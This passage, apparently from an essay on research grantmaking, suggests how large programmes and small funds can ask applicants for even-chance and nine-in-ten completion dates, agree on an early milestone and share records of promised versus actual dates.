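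All six steps can be worthwhile for a large programme. It has enough applicants to hide individual answers in an average, especially if it reviews applications in batches, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now does each quarter. It also makes enough grants to learn from its own records.

A small fund should probably skip the confidential survey and the commissioned estimates. It could ask each applicant for two dates, one by which they have an even chance of a result and one by which they have a nine-in-ten chance, and move both later based on another funder's records. It could then agree on one early milestone with the applicant and record what happened. That might take three or four hours per grant.

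Small funds would learn much faster by sharing their records. A fund that makes five grants a year needs five years to fund 25 projects, and then has to wait for them to finish. Ten such funds together would fund 25 projects in six months. The Alignment Project's funders can already score the same applications, so they could also keep a shared list of promised and actual dates.
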